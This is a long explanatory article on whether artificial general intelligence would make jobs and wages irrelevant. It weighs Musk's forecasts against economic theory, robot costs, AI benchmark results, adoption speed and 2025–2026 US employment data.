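# Would artificial general intelligence make jobs and income irrelevant? Full automation, wages and self-replicating production

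## The claim and the economic terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the work people can do. Definitions differ on whether that includes physical work, and on whether the machines must also be cheaper than the people they replace. Some technologists and economists expect AGI to make paid jobs optional and wages a minor source of income, and a few expect money to stop mattering. They argue partly that if robots can staff the factories that make robots, the number of human workers will no longer limit production, and output could grow much faster than it does now.

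The best-known advocate of this view is Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. He has a stake in the forecast because Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, and his pay package includes a goal of delivering a million humanoid robots (Fore, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, 2026). In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within ten to twenty years. He compared it to growing vegetables, which some people do because they like it, even though buying them is easier (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026 he advised podcast listeners not to bother saving for retirement, saying everyone would have an income that bought whatever they wanted (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, 2026).

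Musk calls this "universal high income", a play on universal basic income, which is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, usually from the government. In an April 2026 post, which the libertarian magazine Reason reprinted in *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), he proposed providing it through federal cheques, which he called the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He argued that the cheques would not cause inflation, because the supply of goods would grow much faster than the supply of money. By September he was telling a Chinese state broadcaster that money might not matter at all.

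Musk spoke differently about jobs at the White House on 29 September 2026. He had just promised that robots and superintelligence would give everyone better medical care than he gets himself when a reporter objected that people without a job would not get it (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). Musk replied that jobs had always changed, citing the human "computers" who once filled whole buildings, working out bank interest by hand. He added that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was strong. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summed up his position as jobs evolving rather than disappearing.

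The example fits that summary badly. The job of human computer did disappear, but employment in general survived because people could move to work that machines could not do. An AI that can do everything would leave no such work. The White House remark and the forecast of optional work are easiest to reconcile as statements about different periods. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reads the remark this way, as a claim that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition.

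Versions of the idea are about a century old. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for a problem he considered temporary. He expected that within a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher, and that a fifteen-hour week would be enough to meet people's needs, except those that depend on being better off than others. Incomes in rich countries have since risen about as much as he predicted, but most full-time workers still work thirty-five hours or more a week. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation within twenty-five years. He still expected people to work, doing the tasks where their disadvantage relative to machines was smallest. From the 1950s to the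 1980s Wassily Leontief, who built the first input-output tables (records of what each industry buys from every other industry), warned that machines might displace workers as they had displaced farm horses, and that society would then need another way to distribute income.

### Four separate claims

"AI will make jobs irrelevant" can mean that people no longer need to work. It can mean that wages fall, so that an hour of work buys less. It can mean that the labour share, the fraction of total income paid for work, falls. Or it can mean that income of any kind stops mattering, because goods are so plentiful that nobody needs income to get them.

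Whether work is optional is a separate question from whether wages are falling, though people often confuse the two. A retired teacher with a good pension does not need to work, whether teachers' pay is rising or falling. A teacher with no pension has to work more if their wage falls. Falling wages on their own therefore make work less optional.

Musk's garden comparison has the same gap. The hobby gardener can grow vegetables for pleasure because other income pays for food from the shop, and the comparison takes that income for granted. The cheques are also in some tension with the forecast about money, since a government has a reason to send cheques only while people still need money to buy things. The two could describe successive stages, but they are different forecasts and need different evidence.

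### The terms, with a bakery

In economics, capital means the equipment and buildings used in production. A bakery's capital includes its oven, mixer, van and building, but not the money in the baker's account, even though that money can buy an oven. In an automated economy, capital also includes the robots and computers.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Suppose three bakers make 300 loaves a day, and a fourth raises this to 360. The fourth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. If each loaf brings in $2 after the cost of flour and fuel, the fourth baker adds $120 a day, and the owner will not pay more than that. Where bakeries compete for staff, they bid the wage up to about $120. All four bakers earn about this much, because the owner could swap any one of them for another. So in a competitive market the wage depends on what one more worker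 would add, which can be very different from what the average worker produces.

The labour share is the fraction of income paid as wages. The same bakery takes in $720 a day after ingredients and pays $480 in wages, so its labour share is two thirds. The other $240 goes to whoever owns the oven and the shop. In whole economies, the labour share has been fairly steady. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models of full automation, count this as one of two regularities that have held through the industrial era. The other is steady growth of output per person. Economists call them the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who described them in 1957. In most of the models reviewed, full automation of production ends both regularities.

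Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if each makes the other more productive. A baker and an oven are complements, since a second oven lets the same baker make more bread. A machine that mixes, shapes and bakes on its own is a substitute for the baker. Most equipment is partly both, so economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using about 10% more machines per worker, the elasticity is one, and the split of income between workers and owners stays the same. The workers' share rises if firms respond by less than that and falls if they respond by more.

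Trammell and Korinek take today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be no greater than one. This means the scarcer input limits output, and because labour is scarcer, centuries of accumulating machinery have not displaced it. In their framework, if AI raised the elasticity above one, capital could drive growth even without more workers.

Wages would not necessarily fall as a result. Unless machines and workers are perfectly interchangeable, adding machines still increases what an extra worker can produce. Labour's income therefore grows even as its share of total income shrinks.

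The remaining term is returns to scale, which describes what happens to output when every input in the model doubles. If a second, identical bakery with its own ovens and staff doubles the bread, returns are constant. If the town has only one busy corner, twice the bakers and ovens will sell less than twice the bread, so a model that counts only bakers and ovens shows decreasing returns. If the larger business can run one big oven that bakes more than twice as much for twice the cost, returns are increasing. When returns are constant and the only inputs are people and machines, adding machines cannot lower the average wage, but it can if there is a third input in fixed supply, such as land.

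### Higher wages with a vanishing labour share

A small invented economy illustrates how far the labour share and the wage can diverge. It has 100 people and machines that are perfect substitutes for them, so people and machines complement each other as little as possible. Each person earns what they produce. The figures are in units of goods per year and ignore wear and raw materials.

| | At the start | Later |
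|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Output and wage per person | 60 | 120 |
| Machines | 40 | 9,880 |
| Output per machine | 100 | 100 |
| Total output | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 1.2% |

The number of machines has doubled almost eight times. People have become twice as productive, perhaps through better tools or methods, so the wage has also doubled. The labour share has still collapsed, because output from machines has grown much more. If people's productivity had instead halved, and the wage had dropped to 30, the labour share would be 0.3%. In both cases almost all income goes to the owners of machines, but a worker in the first case can buy four times as much as a worker in the second. A forecast that the labour share will approach zero therefore gives very little information about what a worker will be able to buy.

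We also can't infer much from it about whether anyone needs to work. If the 100 people own the machines equally, each receives 9,880 from them and 120 from working, and the job really is a hobby. If one person owns every machine, the other 99 live on 120 each, which makes them twice as well off as before but no freer to stop working. Output, wages and the labour share are the same in both cases because only the ownership of the machines differs.

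### The argument in five premises

The full argument, from capable machines to irrelevant income, needs the following steps.

1. Machines can do nearly all paid work, and do it more cheaply than people. On the January podcast Musk said that AI could already do half or more of the jobs that involve no "shaping atoms", meaning no physical work. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune that she also sees full automation as the future of labour. She doubts Musk's dates, because robots are still expensive and highly specialised and because firms have been slow to adopt AI.

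2. Automated industry can reproduce itself, so the machines spread fast. In an interview that the fact-checking organisation Gigafact excerpted, Musk called Optimus an "infinite money glitch", since the robots can make more robots. At Davos in January 2026 he put the economics as a multiplication, which appears in the World Economic Forum's transcript: output is the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots. As arithmetic this is fine. The dispute is over how quickly the number can grow, and what else the robots would need in order to work.

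3. Wages then stop being how most people live. They might fall below what a person needs, or they might rise and still become trivial beside the income from machines. Reason rejects the premise altogether. Its article points out that three centuries of labour-saving machinery have gone along with more jobs, and expects people to keep paying for human company even once AGI exists.

4. People get an income another way. For Musk this means federal cheques. Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, told Fortune that the political structure would matter as much as the technology, and the political will to pay for a universal income may be hard to find.

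5. Output becomes so plentiful that income hardly matters. Musk predicted at Davos that robots would eventually satisfy every want people could think of. In the September interview his illustration was a castle, which robots would build for anyone who asked.

These premises can fail separately, with very different results. If machines take over the work and wages dwindle, but people receive no other income, most people are poor in an economy of enormous output. If they do receive other income but some things stay scarce, work is optional but people still care a great deal about how much they have. The last premise is therefore necessary for income to become irrelevant, but not for work to become optional for everyone.

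Fast self-reproduction mainly affects when full automation arrives. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which a machine able to do any job exists from the outset but costs too much to be worth building. As the economy grows, wages rise while the cost of the machine stays the same, until the machine becomes cheaper than human labour. Firms then start to build these machines, and capital and labour become interchangeable at the margin. The model reaches full automation without any leap in robotics, provided that such machines are possible at some cost and that wages keep rising. But this could take a very long time, and Musk's timeline of ten to twenty years requires a stock of robots that multiplies quickly from a small base.

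The word "nearly" in the first premise also matters. Musk argued at Davos that necessary work and abundance for all cannot coexist, because if people have to do some of the work and only some people can do it, there will not be enough for everyone. This argument is reasonable, but it also counts against his own claim. If even a small part of production still needs people, their numbers could limit everything that depends on it, and that scarcity could keep their wages high.

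## What full automation means and how close machines are to it

The premise that machines can do nearly all work more cheaply than people combines a claim about what is possible with a claim about cost. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines AGI by possibility alone. The definition uses the amount of compute (computing capacity) a machine needs to do as much of each kind of work as one person does. That amount is infinite if no machine can do the work. AGI exists once the amount is finite for all valuable work, even if it is so large that nobody would pay for it. Valuable work here includes physical work, because Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery the work needs.

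Trammell, who wrote the review of growth models with Korinek, sets a harder test for full automation in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI and robots must be able to produce everything people like to consume without human help, using inputs that currently cost less than people currently earn for their part of the work. Because the comparison is with today's wages, a later fall in wages could make some people cheaper than machines again without undoing full automation. The definition also concerns what technology could do, so a world could meet it before anyone had built the robots.

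Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break jobs into tiny tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by the compute a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises as technology improves. If there is a hardest task, the threshold eventually passes it and automation is complete; otherwise, some work always remains for people. The argument that a hardest task exists is that the human brain has finite computing power. They think new occupations don't change this, because a new job only recombines old tiny tasks. Restrepo's definition in effect assumes that there is a hardest task.

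### A therapist, a plumber and a judge

Suppose a therapist charges $100 an hour, and an AI could match the results only by using $400 of compute an hour. Therapy would then pass Restrepo's test but fail Trammell's until the price of compute fell by more than three quarters. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, and doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless team of world experts instead. This argument is persuasive if the client wants to get well, but weaker if the client wants company, because the human is then part of what the client is paying for.

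A plumber's diagnosis may be easy to automate, but the repair needs a machine that can reach behind a boiler and tell whether a screw thread has caught. Such movements are easy for people but take a great deal of computation, whereas computers easily do arithmetic that people find hard. Robotics researchers call this Moravec's paradox. If a robot could do the repair for $300 and a plumber charges $120, automating the repair is possible but not worthwhile. If no robot can do it, automation is neither possible nor worthwhile.

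A society could still require human judges even if software could reach the same rulings as a good judge for a few dollars each. In Korinek and Suh's model, a task that people refuse to automate has the same effect as one that is too complex to automate.

### How much remote work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on paid work that people do at a computer. It uses 240 projects, most of them past jobs bought from freelancers. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a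 reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The gain came partly from better software around the model, including a second agent that criticises the first one's drafts. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

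This does not mean that AI can do 41% of remote jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical work or dealing with other people, and those whose results take time to appear. Many office jobs consist largely of dealing with other people. The failures are also hard to characterise. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that took humans longer. Models took minutes to finish some art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

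The cost test has to count failed attempts too. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, which is less than the median human price. But if only 15.8% of attempts succeed, each acceptable result could cost as much as $950, well above the average human price of $633. At a success rate of 41.3%, the maximum would be about $360. Someone also has to check which results are acceptable. When the Center tried an AI judge on two newer models, the judge overstated their success rates by a factor of two to three.

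### From remote work to robots

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, real-time control and a sense of how objects move. People have also long done skilled physical work through machines. They have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery from a distance. Binder concludes that the hardware is good enough but lacks cheap, competent control.

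The rarity of remote-controlled machines is weak evidence against his view, because they still need a paid operator and so make sense mainly where a person cannot go. AI would remove the cost of the operator. The history is less informative about speed, though. If an expert takes three times as long to do a task through a robot as by hand, an AI that controls the robot equally well will be just as slow.

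Much also depends on what "every remote job" includes. Steering a submersible from a ship is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could, by definition, operate some robots. An AI that could do all desk work might not be able to. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this ability because it contains no physical work.

Hands are the most obvious hardware problem. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) covered a September report that the robots' hands break and their AI copes poorly with unfamiliar situations. A month later, Musk put the first customer deliveries at late 2027, citing hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Binder replies that amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch, and that factories can mount tools directly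 on a robot arm. The hook is good evidence that much work doesn't need five fingers, but its wearer often has another hand to feel with, and nobody can redesign every old house to suit a robot plumber.

Touch and reliability are problems even in simple factory work. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots that separate pieces of slippery fabric, which they must grip firmly enough to hold but not so hard that the cloth distorts. Aitu, their maker, reports a 97% success rate for one type of product and fabric. If a garment needed twenty such steps, and failures were independent, only 54% of garments would be completed without a failure. Robots have done better on other tasks. A different company's robot completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error, and on another production line the same model cut the time for tapping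 a hole from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Aitu's general manager says that the robots can handle individual processes but cannot yet run a whole production flow without people.

Training data for robots is scarce because there is no collection of recorded movements comparable to the text used to train language models. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids on tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The difference shows that the shortage matters a great deal and that collecting more data helps.

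General AI progress may help too. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version. This supports Binder's view that better general models make better robot controllers, although the simulation doesn't test hardware problems such as finger wear. Control does seem to be a large part of what robots lack, but his claim that hardware is not the bottleneck is too strong for the humanoids of 2026.

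### How many robots there are

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Traditionally, these are arms that repeat motions an engineer has programmed. General-purpose machines are far rarer. The federation's first count of humanoids put 2025 sales for industrial and professional use at 7,000 worldwide, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Many buyers wanted them for research or to generate training data, and carmakers piloted them in their plants in single- or double-digit numbers.

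Shipments of humanoid robots have grown quickly since then, but estimates vary widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% in a year, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report the highest figure, more than 40,000, from another Chinese industry body. Even that is less than 1% of the number of industrial robots in operation, and a shipped robot is not necessarily doing useful work.

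### How soon a robot pays for itself

Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for the child-sized Unitree G1 and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus. He considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Over a year of 8,760 hours, it would save $262,800 in wages, nearly nine times its price.

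The calculation leaves out electricity, repairs, computing and idle time, and assumes the robot is as fast as a person. A robot that works at half a person's speed for 5,000 hours a year and costs $5 an hour to run needs about seven months. Aitu estimates 18 months for its fabric robot at current efficiency.

Even if the robot performs perfectly, the six-week figure only applies while robots are scarce. At first, buyers would probably bid the price above $30,000, since a machine that saves $262,800 a year is worth far more than that. As robots became common, their owners would compete for customers, who would not pay $30 an hour for work that another owner's robot does for $10. Trammell notes that cheap robots entering one line of work lower the wage there, even if wages across the economy need not fall. A new robot then saves its buyer less, as the table shows for a robot that still costs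 $30,000 and has no running costs.

| Value of an hour's work | Hours to earn back $30,000 | Time at 24 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| $10 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| $3 | 10,000 | 14 months |
| $1 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |

If the robot wears out after three years, nobody would build one to do work worth $1 an hour. Cheaper robots would shorten the payback period again. A $3,000 robot doing $3-an-hour work earns back its price in the original six weeks. The long-run return therefore depends on how cheaply robots can be made and how much of the manufacturing other robots can do.

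## How fast employers would adopt it, and what jobs and pay show so far

An employer has to buy a machine and reorganise work around it before it replaces anyone, even if the machine would pay for itself in six weeks. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether that step would take a few years or several decades. Musk's timeline of ten to twenty years depends on how long it takes.

### The case for rapid adoption

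Past technologies often spread slowly because buyers had to make many other changes to benefit from them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with electric motors gained little until they rearranged the factory around the motors. An AI agent that does office work requires far fewer changes. It runs on computers the firm already has, works from the same manuals and emails as a new employee, and improves whenever its supplier releases a new version. Once an insurer has set up one agent to handle claims, it can run a thousand copies without training a thousand people. An insurer that handles claims at a tenth of the cost can also undercut its rivals until they copy it or shrink.

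AI companies have adopted their own products about as fast as this argument predicts. Binder writes that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites figures from two of these companies in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who use coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

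Other employers are moving more slowly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the Census Bureau's latest estimate that 25.0% of US workplaces use AI in some business function. In computing and publishing the share is above 60%. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, which slightly supports the view that employers would adopt AI quickly. But a workplace can presumably count as a user if one person drafts letters with a chatbot, so the estimate is a poor measure of how much of the work AI does.

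### The case for slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. In medicine, their main example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

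Liability has a similar effect. Patients can sue a hospital over a missed diagnosis, so it has good reason to test a tool for longer than an advertising agency would. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

Firms can also be slow to adopt AI where no law restricts it. In the research review *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) find that traditional companies often change little about how they are organised even when AI makes individual employees more productive. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the political writer Richard Hanania on why a middle manager might keep staff even if AI could write their reports. Hanania's reasons include having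 people to boss around, someone to share the blame, and loyal allies in office feuds.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable work and on open-ended work. Verifiable work, such as writing a proof or a program that must pass set tests, can quickly be checked for correctness. Open-ended work includes tasks such as deciding which research question is worth a year of effort. When Kapoor and colleagues had the best available agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The difference also affects adoption, because an employer has to pay someone to judge work that no automatic test can check.

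### How each side answers the other

Advocates of rapid adoption can reply that existing firms don't need to change, because new firms without middle managers or old procedures can take their customers. This seems right for markets that anyone can enter, such as translation or web design. The argument is weaker for hospitals and law firms, where a newcomer needs the same licences and faces the same courts. Voters can also slow the expansion of computing capacity. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the 2026 midterms went against development.

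Patel argues that AI may not need to master open-ended work directly, because AI research is largely verifiable. Developers can measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to train or more capable. If AI automates that research, it could produce models that are much better at everything else. Patel points to mathematics, where AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours, apparently without being able to ask deep new questions. He also cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI.

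Sceptics can answer that AI laboratories are among the least typical employers. Their staff build the tools, can test much of their output by computer, and don't need a licence to rewrite their own code. Patel partly concedes this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't be his video editor. One of his critics there, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work is turning a fuzzy goal into something a computer can score, and Patel has no equally strong evidence that AI can do this part.

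On balance, the argument for fast adoption is stronger for software and for office work that customers can easily buy elsewhere, while the argument for slow adoption is stronger for licensed and dangerous work. But the reasons for slow adoption don't imply a permanent limit. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to find ways to make drug testing faster, and a government that wanted AI doctors could change the law. These reasons make 2035 a less likely date for full automation than 2060, but they are little evidence about whether it will eventually arrive.

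### Forecasts, and what would change them

Patel now expects advanced AI much sooner than he used to. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November 2026, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

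Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. They disagree mainly about the chance of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI very rapidly without extra computers. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

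Patel and Erdil may disagree less than their dates of 2030 and 2040 imply. An AI that knows what to do as well as the best surgeon would still need hands to operate, so Patel's milestone could come years before machines can do all work. Erdil has also long stressed that intelligence is only one of the things needed. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, one of them compares AI to horsepower, which mattered in the Industrial Revolution only alongside changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived.

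Patel's forecast depends on progress in AI research carrying over to everything else. If the models of 2028 are far better at mathematics and code but still can't edit a video, he should choose a later date. Erdil should choose an earlier one if research speeds up greatly while the amount of computing stays the same. METR's finding doesn't show that this has happened, because it covers well-scoped tasks and a period in which AI companies were also adding computers. An early check will be whether, as Erdil predicts for 2027, AI can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

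Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test with newer models. If a model writes a paper that reviewers accept, that would weaken half of their case. The other half would weaken if hospitals and courts adopted AI as quickly as software firms have. The case for rapid adoption is wrong if AI passes the open-ended tests and ordinary firms still give it little of their work for another decade.

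### Jobs and layoffs

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, US unemployment was lower than when he made the forecast, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
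|---|---|---|
| People working or looking for work | 171.5 million | 170.5 million |
| People employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| People unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment rate of graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |

The unemployment rate fell because a million people left the labour force over the year. Employment also fell slightly. Payrolls, which are measured in a separate survey of employers, shrank by 6,000 in November after average gains of 67,000 a month. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes one economist, Carl Weinberg, who calls the report "awesomely strong" because employers are running out of people to hire. The same release contains little evidence that AI has driven people to give up looking for work. Only 328,000 people said they had stopped looking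 because they believed there were no jobs for them, 120,000 fewer than in October.

Companies have directly attributed few layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone. The bank's count leaves out jobs that firms stopped filling. Its model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June.

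Companies' explanations for job cuts are also unreliable. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. AI's ability to replace people can't have fallen by 97% in five months, as the total did. The total probably depends heavily on a few large announcements and on which explanation is popular at the time.

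*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. Three per cent of all employed Americans would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. The gap may exist because workers blame AI too readily or because most AI job losses never appear in a company announcement, and neither source shows which explanation is right.

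Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. The layoff figure counts announcements, while this one measures a departure from a trend, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished.

The absence of job losses so far could also depend on the state of the economy. Clerks, secretaries and machine operators lost ground in American employment mainly when the economy shrank. Their share of all workers dropped in four downturns between the early 1980s and 2020, and stayed down once growth returned. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) describes research by the bank's Joseph Briggs, who finds that firms tend to save automation layoffs for downturns. Goldman therefore expects larger losses after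 2027. This is plausible, but it means that the absence of losses can't count against the forecast until a recession comes.

### Productivity and the share of income paid for work

If AI were already doing a large part of the economy's work, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. Lichtenberg judges that AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution, with American spending on AI hardware $697 billion above its 2022 level. Yet Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the productivity gains for individual workers who use AI at 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. Gains of this size can still add little to output per hour across the economy. If a quarter of workplaces use AI for a tenth of their work, and it makes that work 20% more productive, the overall increase is only 0.5%.

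The share of income paid for work looks more like what the theory of full automation predicts. It has fallen in rich countries since the 1980s, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

An hour's pay also bought roughly 0.7% less in November than a year earlier, because average hourly earnings rose 3.0% while prices rose about 3.7%. Unless output per hour is falling too, a drop like this almost always shrinks workers' share of income.

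It is hard to establish how much AI has contributed to the fall in the labour share. The share began to fall long before chatbots, and pay often lags behind prices when inflation is high. The AI boom could also lower workers' share without replacing anybody, if chip makers and data-centre owners earn large profits from it. A falling share would be much stronger evidence of automation if it were concentrated in the industries where AI does the most work.

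### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI has affected employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It compares 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group fell by 16% relative to the other. The calculation allows for shocks to each firm, so employers shrinking all their departments would not explain the result.

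Experienced workers saw no such decline. The losses among young workers were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them, and the pattern remained when the economists left out technology firms or jobs that people can do from home. Pay changed much less than employment. These results are consistent with employers keeping existing staff and advertising fewer junior posts.

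The three economists published a revised version in August 2026, which 冷眸's *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026) summarised on the Chinese site Huxiu. A simpler measure that doesn't adjust for shocks to each firm shows the gap growing from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mainly through reduced hiring. Roughly, if the less exposed group stands at 100 relative to its past trend, the exposed group stands at 81, which doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations had not collapsed.

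In their revision, the economists are cautious about what caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. The results of the more convincing test, which accounts for changes in each firm's overall hiring, now depend more on how the economists set up the calculation.

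In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for these effects in a national household survey. They reasoned that summer 2026 was the first good chance to see them, because new graduates were looking for work and AI was in wide use. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among either older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly that summer. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

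These results conflict less than they seem. A graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a teacher lowers employment in exposed occupations but does not raise unemployment. A household survey also includes far fewer recent graduates than ADP's millions of records, so it could miss a moderate effect. Together, the results suggest that some young people can't get into particular careers and are mostly finding other work, although how much of this AI has caused remains unclear.

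Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects of less than 1% in Denmark, but falls of 20–50% in demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation on online freelance platforms. Young people may not be the worst affected. Among workers who lose a job to technology, those aged 35 and over suffer most, according to Goldman research in Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). This could still fit with evidence that young people are hit hardest, since they may suffer more when firms stop hiring, while older workers have more to lose from a layoff.

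### Why these figures say little about full automation

If AI does 90% of the work of translating a document and a person does the rest, demand for translations has to grow tenfold to keep every translator employed. Lower prices might bring in some of that demand. If AI does 99%, demand has to grow a hundredfold. At 100%, no amount of demand keeps translators employed, unless customers specifically want a human. In a remark that Fortune reported in May 2026, Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. That may describe the next few years well, but it doesn't apply once AI can do the whole job.

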